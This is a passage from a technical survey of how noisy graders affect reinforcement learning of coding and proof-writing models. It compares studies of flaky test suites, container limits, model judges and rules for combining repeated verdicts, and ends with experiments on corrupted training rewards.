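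Artificial load exposed some flakes that normal runs missed. One test, which sent two web requests through a recording program and checked that both were recorded, failed 51 of 100 runs under load and none without it. But across the sample, the loaded runs caught only two more flaky tests than the normal runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. The load also cut short the runs of 18 tests, which would have made flakes harder to see. The study excluded order-dependent tests and covered only the 137 tests that the researchers managed to install and run both ways.

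Long tests may need the most reruns. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2024) analyzes 1.5 million production test runs of SAP HANA, a large commercial database, and about 130,000 deliberate reruns on idle weekend machines. Longer tests flaked more often, with a correlation of 0.74 in production and 0.79 in the reruns. Both correlations were calculated on tests grouped by duration into five-minute bands, so the relationship for individual tests is probably weaker.

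The number of tests SAP's infrastructure ran per hour did not correlate with flakiness. This does not rule out flakes caused by load on one machine, because SAP spreads its tests over about 1,000 computers, and total traffic can rise without leaving any particular test short of processor time.

### Accepted patches graded again

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 long programming tasks, 731 of them public. The first study in Ding and colleagues' October 2026 paper used version 1 of the public tasks to test whether the grader's offline option would reject patches that the official, networked grader had accepted.

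The researchers selected 120 tasks and took up to four accepted patches for each. They added the reference solution, an empty patch and, where available, one patch that the official grader had rejected. Every patch ran three times in each of three setups:

- The baseline had no network but used a local copy of the packages that the patch would normally download.
- The offline setup had no network and only the packages already in the container.
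- The restored setup added the patch's own dependencies to the container, but left out later versions of the project under repair, which might contain the fix.

A patch counted as a loss if it passed all the baseline and restored runs but failed all three offline runs with a network error in the log. The researchers set this rule and a 3% threshold for the loss rate before collecting the main data.

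Of the 312 accepted patches sampled, 281 met the conditions for analysis, and none of those failed an offline or restored run. Only 59 of the 281, all written in Go, ran under setups that differed, and these produced the 4.95% upper limit described earlier. The other 222 each ran nine times under identical conditions without failing.

This record is weaker evidence that random errors are rare than it appears, because the study analysed only patches that had passed the official grader and then all three baseline runs, which favoured stable patches. By calculation, a patch that passes half its runs meets both conditions only 6% of the time, compared with 41% for one that passes 80% of runs and 81% for one that passes 95%. These conditions suit the study's purpose, which was to detect consistent rejection by an offline grader, but they remove many of the patches that would reveal flakiness.

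The excluded patches also leave the offline result uncertain. Eleven were excluded because the baseline did not reproduce their official acceptance, although the reference solution passed on the same tasks. Some may be flaky, and others may have needed files that the local copy lacked. Counting all 11 as losses gives a weighted loss rate of 3.90%, above the 3% threshold. For Go alone, counting the 13 excluded patches as rejections raises the upper limit from 4.95% to 27.17%.

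The officially rejected patch mentioned earlier, which passed one of nine runs, passed in the restored setup. The study counted this as a safety failure because its rules did not allow the restored setup to accept a patch that both other setups had rejected. Best-of-9 would give this patch full reward, the mean of its nine verdicts would give 0.11, and a majority vote would give zero.

### An agent's archive graded again

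The second study used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and promotes new versions according to their test results. The archive holds 6,006 evaluations of patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Ding and colleagues selected 1,929 of them and ran each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. None of the 11,574 runs timed out or ran out of memory.

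With four processors, only two evaluations had mixed verdicts across their three runs, and both were for the same task from Sphinx, a documentation generator. Cutting the processor allowance to a quarter changed the majority verdict on these two evaluations and no others.

| Comparison | Evaluations that differ, out of 1,929 |
|---|---|
| Three runs on one machine with four processors | 2 (0.10%) |
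| Majority with four processors and with a quarter of one | 2 (0.10%) |
| Archived verdict and majority of the reruns | 23 (1.19%) |
| Majority on the first machine and on a second | 10 (0.52%) |
| Majority with the original image and with a rebuilt one | 16 (0.83%) |

The 0.07% figure comes from the first row. Each mixed evaluation had two verdicts one way and one the other, so two of its three pairs of runs disagreed, while all pairs in the other 1,927 evaluations agreed. At this level of noise, the formula for dividing a budget between rollouts and regrading gives k = 0.17 if half the rollouts are correct and a rollout costs as much as 20 grading runs. Even if a rollout costs as much as 200 grading runs, k is about 0.5. Because k is below 1 in both cases, one grading run per rollout is enough, and any remaining money is better spent on more rollouts.

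With four processors, only the Sphinx task, one of 200, had mixed verdicts, so the average understates how noisy that task was. The 1,929 evaluations came from 15 versions of the agent, so the Sphinx task had at most 15 evaluations, and at least 13% of them flaked. Repeating the grading on every task would have spent nearly all the extra runs on tasks where they changed nothing. Finding the Sphinx task and repairing or removing it would have been more efficient.

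The 23 archived verdicts that differed from the majority also differed from all six reruns. Seven followed a change to the list of tests that one Astropy task required, and nine came from the two tasks, described earlier, whose tests fetch a web address. The other seven were for patches to one Django task, which the archive listed as failures but which passed all 42 runs on the first machine. When one of the researchers repeated the experiment on a second machine, the same patches failed all 42 runs with database errors like those in the archive, for reasons the researchers did not identify.

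For these seven patches, reruns on either machine alone would give a flake rate of zero. All four rules for combining verdicts would give full reward on the first machine and none on the second, however many times the grader ran. The reruns on each machine were perfectly correlated, so six runs gave no more information than one. Over the whole experiment, 59 of the 11,574 runs ended differently on the two machines, and 42 of those came from these seven patches.

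Rebuilding the container images produced similar shifts. Eight Astropy evaluations failed every run with the original image and passed every run with the rebuilt one. The original image's logs show errors in the test suite, and the two images had different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests. The researchers did not test whether the pytest version caused the difference. The other eight changes were in seven Django evaluations and one Sphinx evaluation, most of which had tests that are sensitive to timing or were already unstable.

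A consistent failure can also mean that the tests never ran properly. Ding and colleagues searched the logs for signs of this, such as missing results or a crash after the last result. All three runs showed such signs in 189 of the 1,929 evaluations (9.8%), and a stricter search flagged 150. The search is imprecise and also flagged some suites that had finished. Its results are still a reason to read the logs of tasks that fail every time, which an audit of mixed verdicts would skip.

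Software updates can cause the same problem on a larger scale. A newer version of the SWE-bench grader found no usable test results in any of the 6,006 archived logs because it looks for markers that the old logs lack. Once the researchers added the markers, its pass or fail verdicts matched the old grader's on every evaluation.

None of these changes affected which agent version was best or how the three variants of the system ranked. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to reverse the result. In training, by contrast, a single wrong verdict changes that rollout's reward and the advantages of its whole group.

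### Filters that rerun the reference solution

Researchers commonly remove unstable tasks from training sets before training begins. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three reruns to filter tasks from two public collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, then trained a coding agent on those that remained. The filter left 2,272 tasks from SWE-Gym and 1,200 from SWE-rebench. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 tasks, so the filter removed 6.8% of them if it started with the full collection.

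That is a much larger share than the one task in 200 that flaked in the archive study, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The training method returns to an earlier point in an agent's run and tries a different action from there, so it depends on the whole environment behaving the same way each time. The archive study covered only final verdicts. Its tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already checked.

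Requiring a reference solution to pass three reruns removes the least stable tasks but leaves many moderately flaky ones. A solution that fails 20% of runs still passes three in a row about half the time. The filter therefore lowers the average flake rate but doesn't guarantee a low rate for any particular task.

Some pipelines are more lenient. Ding and colleagues cite one from the company Prime Intellect that retries a failed run of the reference solution up to ten times. If one pass is enough to admit the task, this is the best-of-k rule applied to the task itself, and a reference solution that fails half its runs would get through more than 99.9% of the time. Retrying can keep a good task from being rejected because of a temporary outage, but it also admits the tasks whose rewards will be noisiest.

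A filter based on the reference solution can miss random errors in other patches. Ding and colleagues encountered the intermittent Go crash described earlier when they followed their first study with 63 more Go tasks. On two of these tasks, the crash made a model's patch fail one of three offline runs. On one of the two, the reference solution also crashed once, so a filter could have caught the problem. On the other, the reference solution passed all three baseline runs and all three offline runs, so a filter using those six runs would have admitted the task as stable.

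Systematic errors are even harder to find by rerunning tests. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues ran the reference tests "several times" in each environment and dropped any problem that did not pass consistently. Human reviewers then checked whether each test was relevant to the task description and not too broad. Even so, according to Ding and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks, or about 219, are broken.

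The faults that OpenAI counted include tests that reject working solutions. For example, a task may ask for a clear error message while its test requires the exact wording used in the reference solution. The reference then passes every time, and a correct patch with different wording fails every time, so rerunning the test can't reveal the fault. Finding it takes a second correct solution or a person who compares the test with the task description.

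The maintainers released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro on 22 September 2026, with 642 tasks and new container images. They report that the reference solution passes the tests for every task. This shows that each task has at least one accepted solution, but it does not measure how often the tests reject other correct ones.

### Limits that every rerun shares

A container's memory and time limits apply to every run, so a limit that is too tight can repeatedly produce the same wrong verdict. Anthropic measured the effect of such limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends memory and processor capacity for each task. Its engineers had noticed that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to whether the model could solve them.

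The cause was how their system enforced the recommendations. It guaranteed each container the recommended amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The benchmark's official leaderboard used a more lenient system. To measure the difference, the engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate hardly changed between strict enforcement and three times the resources, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the resources and no limit, success rose by almost four percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as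 installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. Overall, success was six points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the usual memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Both experiments reran the agent, not a grader on fixed patches, so they do not measure flake rates. But a grader's container also has a memory limit. If a correct patch's memory use varies around that limit, it fails some runs, and reruns can reveal the problem. Reruns can't reveal it if the patch always needs more memory than the grader allows, because every run fails.

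Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which the system kills it, and choosing the gap between the two by experiment. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount removed about two thirds of the infrastructure errors without clearly raising scores.

### Outputs from a model in training

Reinforcement learning grades whatever the current model writes, but these studies mostly reran other code. Admission filters use the reference solution. Ding and colleagues' first study used patches that the official grader had already accepted, plus a smaller number that it had rejected. The reference solutions and accepted patches are likely to be more stable than a random rollout, because they had already passed at least once.

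The archive study comes closer because its 1,929 evaluations include patches that an agent wrote and was tested on, and the archive listed only 769 of the evaluations as successes. But the agent versions were mostly high-scoring, and the tasks came from three Python projects, with Django accounting for 73% of the evaluations. A model early in training may write more programs that hang, leak memory or depend on timing.

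The grading setup also had fewer sources of noise than many training systems have. The main experiments ran at most 24 containers at a time, each with its own four processors. The quarter-processor runs tested the effect of slower computation, but not of many graders competing for the same disk or memory. None of the containers had network access, so tests that need the network would fail consistently, whereas with a connection they might pass on most runs and fail on some. Network access caused 42 of the 100 flakes that Gruber and colleagues examined by hand, so the 0.07% figure could considerably understate the noise in a grader with a live connection.

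None of these studies regraded a random sample of rollouts drawn during training. A team could measure its own grader's flake rate by saving such a sample at several points in training, then regrading it on different machines and days with the same limits and a similar load.

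## Experiments on fixed outputs: averaging, voting and strict acceptance compared

Rerunning a coding grader rarely changes the verdict, but rerunning a model grader changes it often enough for the combining rule to matter. In experiments on outputs with known labels, strict acceptance beats majority voting at checking mathematical proofs, and averaging improves the ranking of scored answers. The studies use different graders and tasks, and none compares the mean, the majority and the strictest verdict on the same outputs.

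### Requiring every run to accept a proof

In an ICML 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with the worst-of-k rule, which they call pessimistic verification. A language model reads a problem and a proposed proof, then answers true or false. They prompt it to accept proofs whose only flaws are small and easy to fix, and to reject any proof with a critical error. The model does this several times in parallel at temperature 1.0, and one rejection fails the proof.

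The comparison used 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) level problems. The researchers counted a proof as correct only if it had received all seven points. They also tested strict acceptance on Hard2Verify, which has 200 model-written solutions with human annotations, and on a set of university-level problems. GPT-5 labelled the university set, so results on that set don't measure agreement with human graders.

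On the 300 proofs, majority voting hardly improved as the number of runs grew, while strict acceptance improved steadily. The researchers then dropped majority voting from their other experiments. Their main measure was balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, which is high only if both shares are high.

Huang and colleagues attribute the flat curve to single runs that usually miss the error. That would mean the grader catches the error in fewer than half of its runs, while majority voting helps only if it does so in more than half. But the balanced F1 of 0.78 and 92.3% acceptance of correct proofs for GPT-5-mini, one of their two main test models, imply that a single run rejects about 68% of flawed proofs on average. If every flawed proof had that same chance of rejection, a majority of three would reject about 75%. For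 a grader this accurate, a flat curve would mean that it catches some flawed proofs in most runs and misses others in most runs. Majority voting can't help with the proofs it usually misses, but strict acceptance can, because it needs only one run to find the error.

Two other methods in the paper also reject a proof at the first reported error, but they do not repeat the same check. One splits the proof into short chunks and asks the model to examine each chunk closely. The other, progressive verification, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Each call looks at a different part of the proof, so any improvement reflects both the extra runs and the closer reading.

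| GPT-5-mini | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Tokens used, relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 92.3% | about 68% | 0.78 | 1 |
| Worst-of-12 | 76% to 92% | at least 81% | 0.87 | 12 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85.7% | 84.2% | 0.85 | 2.4 |

The ranges for worst-of-12 are calculated by assuming that the worst-of-12 balanced F1 comes from the same 300 proofs, as the matching single-run figures suggest. The calculation also relies on the fact that extra runs can only lower acceptance under this rule.

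Strict acceptance rejected far fewer correct proofs than the formula for identical pass probabilities predicts. If each correct proof passed each run with probability 0.923, only 38% would pass all 12, and balanced F1 would fall to about 0.55. The measured balanced F1 is 0.87, so GPT-5-mini must accept most correct proofs almost every time and repeatedly reject a small group of them. Those repeated rejections are systematic errors, unless the human labels are wrong.

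The weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, gained more from repetition. Its balanced F1 rose from 0.52 with one run to 0.77 with 12. The models tested accepted similar shares of correct proofs but differed widely in the share of flawed proofs they rejected. Strict acceptance therefore improves the rejection of flawed proofs, which is what weaker graders do worst.

### Real errors among the apparent false failures

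Some of the human labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs from IMO-GradingBench that human graders had labelled correct but progressive verification had rejected. They sorted the rejections by whether the model had found a critical error, a minor flaw or no real problem.

| Model | Rejections reviewed | Unfounded objection | Minor flaw | Critical error that annotators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
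| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false failures were correct rejections and eight were unfounded. The other 15 are harder to classify because the flaws were real but minor, and the prompt had told the models to accept proofs with flaws that were easy to fix. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded, so its false failures were mostly grading errors.

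The harm from strict acceptance therefore depends on the grader. With a strong model, part of the measured loss of correct proofs comes from faulty labels, while further runs of a weak model mainly add bad objections. This evidence is a small sample that the progressive method's developers classified themselves. They reviewed only that method's rejections, so the proportions may differ for plain reruns.

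### How precision and recall change with more runs

Barkallah and colleagues used the same strict rule with a different kind of check. Their method, pseudo-formalization, rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A model checks each module, and another model call turns the reported errors into a verdict.

The study measures the grader's recall, which is the share of known errors that it flags, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that match a known error. Extra runs only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same as the number of runs, k, increases, while precision tends to fall.

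The researchers compared pseudo-formalization with a judge that reads the original proof directly and repeats the check k times. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors. Measured precision was low, but true precision may be higher because the papers probably also contain undisclosed errors.

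The third test used 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. With one run of GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the direct judge. More runs raised pseudo-formalization's recall to 0.71, about one extra error out of 24, but left the direct judge's recall almost unchanged, apparently because it missed the same errors in every run.

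This test is also the closest to a true rerun of pseudo-formalization, because every run checked the same rewritten proof. In the other two tests, each run produced a new rewrite, so part of the gain from extra runs may come from checking the proof in different forms.

### Confirming an objection before it counts

Strict acceptance can reject a correct proof because of one unfounded objection. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling rule that guards against this by checking the objections. A verifier trained on proofs scored by mathematicians writes an analysis of a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor errors, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. A second check, meta-verification, tests whether the problems reported in an analysis exist and justify the score.

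The rule labels each new proof in three steps:

1. The verifier produces n independent analyses of the proof.
2. Each analysis that reports a problem goes through m meta-verification checks, and it counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a problem that holds up, it gets 1. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

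The rule takes the lowest score, as worst-of-k does, but requires confirmation first. The majority vote in the second step is on a specific objection, not the whole proof. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a stated objection is easier than finding a problem from scratch, so majority voting may work for checking objections even where it fails for finding them.

An example with invented rates shows the effect. Suppose one analysis finds the error in a flawed proof 30% of the time and raises a false objection to a correct proof 5% of the time. Meta-verification confirms 90% of real problems and 20% of false ones. There are nine analyses, two valid ones are needed for a low label, all objections give the same score, and all errors are independent. The calculated outcomes are:

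| Rule | Flawed proof accepted | Correct proof rejected | Left without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 9 | 90% | below 0.01% | none |
| Worst-of-9 | 4% | 37% | none |
| Two confirmed objections | 6% | 0.3% | 20% of flawed, 8% of correct |

In this example, confirmation removes nearly all the false failures of worst-of-9 and keeps most of its ability to find errors. However, it requires additional checks and leaves some proofs unlabelled. The unlabelled proofs are likely to include many of the difficult cases.

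In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. They used the labels to retrain the verifier, whose scores then served as rewards for the proof-writing model. The rule therefore does not combine several verdicts into a reward for each rollout.

### Averaging scores to rank answers

Lail and Markham studied ranking, where a judge compares answers to the same question. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one answer labelled best and three others. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 at temperature 1.0, with extended reasoning turned off. A question counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than all three others, so a tie for first place counted as an error.

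Averaging eight scores per answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at about five times the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 82.7%. About 70% of the gain came with the first three scores.

Smaller models gained more. Costs in the table are relative to scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4.

| Judge | One score | Mean of eight | Cost of the mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
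| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores from the mini model cost only slightly more than one from the full model and were 7.5 percentage points more accurate. Adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt, such as an instruction to check the mathematical reasoning, raised the full model's single-score accuracy by three points at almost no cost. A team should probably try a better prompt or a cheaper model before paying for repeated calls to an expensive one.

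Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The earlier tie rates, 20.4% with one score and 4.5% with eight, imply that GPT-5.4 preferred a wrong answer outright on 7.9% of questions with one score and 14.0% with eight. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have given about 82% accuracy with one score and 84% with eight. The judge's ranking may therefore have improved much less than the 9.8-point gain in accuracy suggests.

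That affects how far the result applies to training. In group-relative training, two tied rollouts get equal advantages, which loses information but doesn't reward the worse rollout over the better one. Averaging would turn many of those ties into correct preferences and some into wrong ones.

Averaging also raised accuracy at temperature zero, from 72.5% to 77.1%, where scores still varied between calls. Lail and Markham found that the spread of an answer's scores only weakly predicted wrong judgments. The AUC was about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that many wrong judgments come with scores that agree.

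### Why the studies favour different rules

The proof studies favour strict acceptance because their graders miss errors more often than they flag errors that aren't there. Gupta and Joshi find the same tendency among model graders in general. One model checking mathematical answers passed 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But they also cite a reward model that passed only 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Strict acceptance would make that grader worse, because it would reject even more correct responses.

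The type of verdict also matters. A true/false verdict on a proof records only pass or fail, so repeated runs can help only by changing the decision. A score from 1 to 10 is finer-grained, and averaging can reveal a small but consistent difference between two answers. Taking the lowest of eight scores would discard most of that detail and make the result depend on one unusually low score. But Lail and Markham tested only the mean, so their results do not show that it beats other rules.

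Accepting answers requires a pass mark, whereas ranking them only requires putting them in the right order. A judge that gives every answer two points too many can still rank them perfectly, but it will accept bad answers if the pass mark is fixed. Group-relative training with a pass/fail grader involves both tasks, because the grader has to classify each rollout as acceptable or not before training compares the rollouts with one another.

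Shao and colleagues use all three kinds of rule in one system. They measure the quality of finished proofs by majority vote over 8 or 32 analyses. During a search, they rank proofs by average score over 64 analyses to choose which ones to improve. The search on a problem ends early only if a proof passes all 64.

Such a strict stopping rule is workable in a search, even though a correct proof that passes each run with probability 0.99 has only a 53% chance (0.99^64) of passing all 64. A false failure only extends the search, which keeps many candidate proofs and can run for up to 16 rounds. In training, a false failure would push the model away from a correct proof.

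### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Reruns can't correct an error that one model makes every time, so an alternative is to ask several different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged once, at temperature zero, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

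The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of runs then gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

For estimating an average error rate, nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Five were equivalent to 1.96, and at the same correlation no number of judges could exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

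The panel's accuracy of 72.0% was barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But choosing the best judge requires labelled examples, so a team without them may still prefer a panel to an arbitrary single model. The ambiguity of some sentence pairs does not fully explain the result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

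A panel differs from reruns of one judge because each model has its own pass probability for a given output, so one model may always find an error that another always misses. Nine reruns of one model share the same pass probability, so they can remove only the randomness in its sampling. Suppose a judge is always right on 60% of items, always wrong on 20% and right half the time on the rest. One run is right 70% of the time, and so is a majority of nine, because voting cannot correct the consistent errors and a majority is still right only half the time on the last 20%. Across all items, the error correlation between two runs is 0.76, so nine reruns provide about 1.3 effective votes.

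The number of effective votes does not determine which rule to use, because a panel that requires unanimous acceptance could benefit from one member that detects an unusual error, even if the other members' votes largely repeat one another. Adding dissimilar models may help more than adding similar ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial judges and open-weight ones on an earlier version of RewardBench. But the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote, because weaker judges can outvote stronger ones.

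### Why accuracy on fixed outputs is not enough

A rule that is accurate on a fixed set of outputs may still fail as a training reward, because the model's outputs change during training and the grader's errors can change with them. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of incorrect responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If all incorrect responses from a model had the same chance of rejection, a majority vote over three grading runs would raise the first figure to 76% but lower the second to 8%. A team that chose majority voting after testing it on early outputs could therefore harm training later.

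Labelled datasets also mix outputs from many problems, whereas group-relative training compares rollouts on the same problem. A grader can look accurate on a mixed set by passing most solutions to easy problems and failing most solutions to hard ones. Such a grader may hardly distinguish correct from incorrect rollouts on a single problem. A better test would use several outputs per problem and measure accuracy within each group.

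Huang and colleagues went beyond grading labelled proofs and used repeated checks to guide revisions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO when it answered directly, and 17 when it revised its proofs until they passed 12 checks. Revising this way used about ten times as many tokens. The experiment covered only six problems and didn't test revision without repeated checks, so the four extra points can't be credited to strict acceptance alone. It left the model's weights unchanged.

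Training adds a further risk because it reinforces whatever the grader passes, including outputs passed by mistake, even if such mistakes were rare in the test set. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often a model in training would trigger these mistakes, though they note that no study has measured this directly.

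## Training experiments: what noisy and aggregated rewards do to the policy

Rerunning a grader is worth the compute only if cleaner verdicts lead to a better model. Reruns can normally recover at most the performance gap between a model trained on noisy verdicts and the same model trained on correct ones. Researchers have measured this gap by deliberately corrupting rewards. When 10% to 20% of verdicts are wrong, the gap ranges from less than one percentage point to about 13, depending on the model and on whether the errors affect single outputs or whole groups.

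### Errors that hit one output or a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and flipped test results at random during training, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. They used Mostly Basic Python Problems, a dataset with 374 training and 90 validation problems. Each program's reward was the fraction of three unit tests it passed, and they compared rollouts in groups of 16. They evaluated the trained models with the true test results.

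The experiments used four patterns of error, each with a 10% chance of a flip. The table gives the best validation reward each model reached.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all 16 rollouts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all 16 rollouts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

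Errors in single rollouts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.4 points. Each single-rollout figure comes from only one or two training runs.

The evidence on whole-group flips is stronger, with 37 runs of Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two fixed evaluations late in training, the loss was 0.5 to 0.8 points at flip rates from 5% to 20%, 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. The loss at 20% could be larger, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

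Whole-group flips do little harm because they reverse the order of the rollouts without otherwise changing it. Replacing every reward r in a group with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage. With a flip rate of 10%, nine groups in ten have the correct advantages and one has the opposite sign, so the expected advantages are 80% of their correct size. Flipping the rewards of single rollouts at the same rate also shrinks the expected reward gap to 80%. J is 0.8 in both cases, so it does not predict the difference in training results.

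Solved tasks probably explain part of it. If all 16 rollouts are correct, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so the advantages stay at zero. If each reward instead flips separately with probability 10%, all 16 stay equal with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. In the other 81% of solved groups, noise alone produces nonzero advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies them.

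Most grader flakes resemble noise that flips the verdicts of single rollouts. A timeout or crash usually affects one container, and a model judge samples separately for each output. A network outage can hit a whole group, but it marks every rollout as failed instead of inverting the verdicts, so all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

Another set of runs by Plesner and colleagues suggests that losing such groups may do little harm. In one setting, half the groups lost all their differences in test reward, 2.5% had them reversed, and the rest were intact. The best validation reward was 0.896, close to the 0.900 for correct rewards, though this setting was run only once. Responses with no code block still received a fixed penalty in every experiment, so the model could learn to format its answers even from the corrupted groups.

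In the same set of runs, Plesner and colleagues varied the false-pass and false-failure rates separately, but applied each error to a whole group. They show algebraically that swapping the two rates then leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged, so differences between runs with swapped rates give a rough measure of chance variation. These differences were up to 2.6 points. The losses of 3.0 to 4.6 points from single-rollout errors are larger, but not by enough to determine their exact size.

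These flip rates are also far above those of a good coding grader. In the archive of coding-agent patches described earlier, two runs on one machine disagreed about 0.07% of the time, so a single run was wrong at random roughly 0.035% of the time. If the drop in performance shrank in proportion to the error rate, the 4.6 points lost at 10% would become less than 0.02 points, which is too small to measure in training. Reruns are more useful for noisy model judges.

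### False passes and false failures at the same J

Rad and colleagues decided separately for each rollout whether to flip its verdict, using different flip rates for correct and incorrect programs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems in groups of eight for 1,410 steps, and ran every setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| False-pass rate | False-failure rate | J | Solved after training | Gain |
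|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

At a J of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false failures. The difference was about 1.3 points before rounding, or eight validation problems. The published table doesn't show the spread across the five runs.

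The low starting accuracy explains this difference better than the theory Rad and colleagues link it to. When most outputs are wrong, a high false-pass rate mixes many false passes into nearly every group, and they raise the standard deviation that divides the advantages. False failures leave few passes, but all of them are correct. Rad and colleagues' theory, which describes how fast errors disappear late in training, predicts faster late progress when there are no false failures, the opposite of the result.

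A calculation for groups of eight supports this. If every task has the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and an incorrect rollout is 0.75 with only false failures and 0.60 with only false passes. If the accuracy is 87.2% instead, the two figures are reversed. False failures should therefore be more harmful than false passes on tasks that the model has nearly mastered.

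This gives limited support to worst-of-k, which produces more false failures but fewer false passes. If two rules have about the same J, the stricter one is probably better on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. But J mattered more in these runs. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 added 2.6 to 4.0 points, while the choice between the two error types at a J of 0.3 made a difference of 1.3 points. A strict rule that lowers J is a poor choice even on hard tasks, unless the drop is small.

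### More reruns or more training steps

Noise might only slow training, in which case extra training steps could replace repeated grading. In Rad and colleagues' model, any grader with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, and halving J roughly doubles the steps needed. Their experiments stopped after two passes through the data, so they do not show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

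Rerunning the grader can be a more compute-efficient way to speed up training. Suppose a grader has 20% false passes and 10% false failures, and a rollout takes as much compute as 20 grading runs. A majority vote of three that stops once two verdicts agree needs about 2.3 grading runs per rollout, which raises total compute by 6%. It also raises J by 24%, from 0.70 to 0.87. If training speeds up roughly in proportion to J, the reruns save several times as much compute as they add. This calculation assumes that all grading errors are random.

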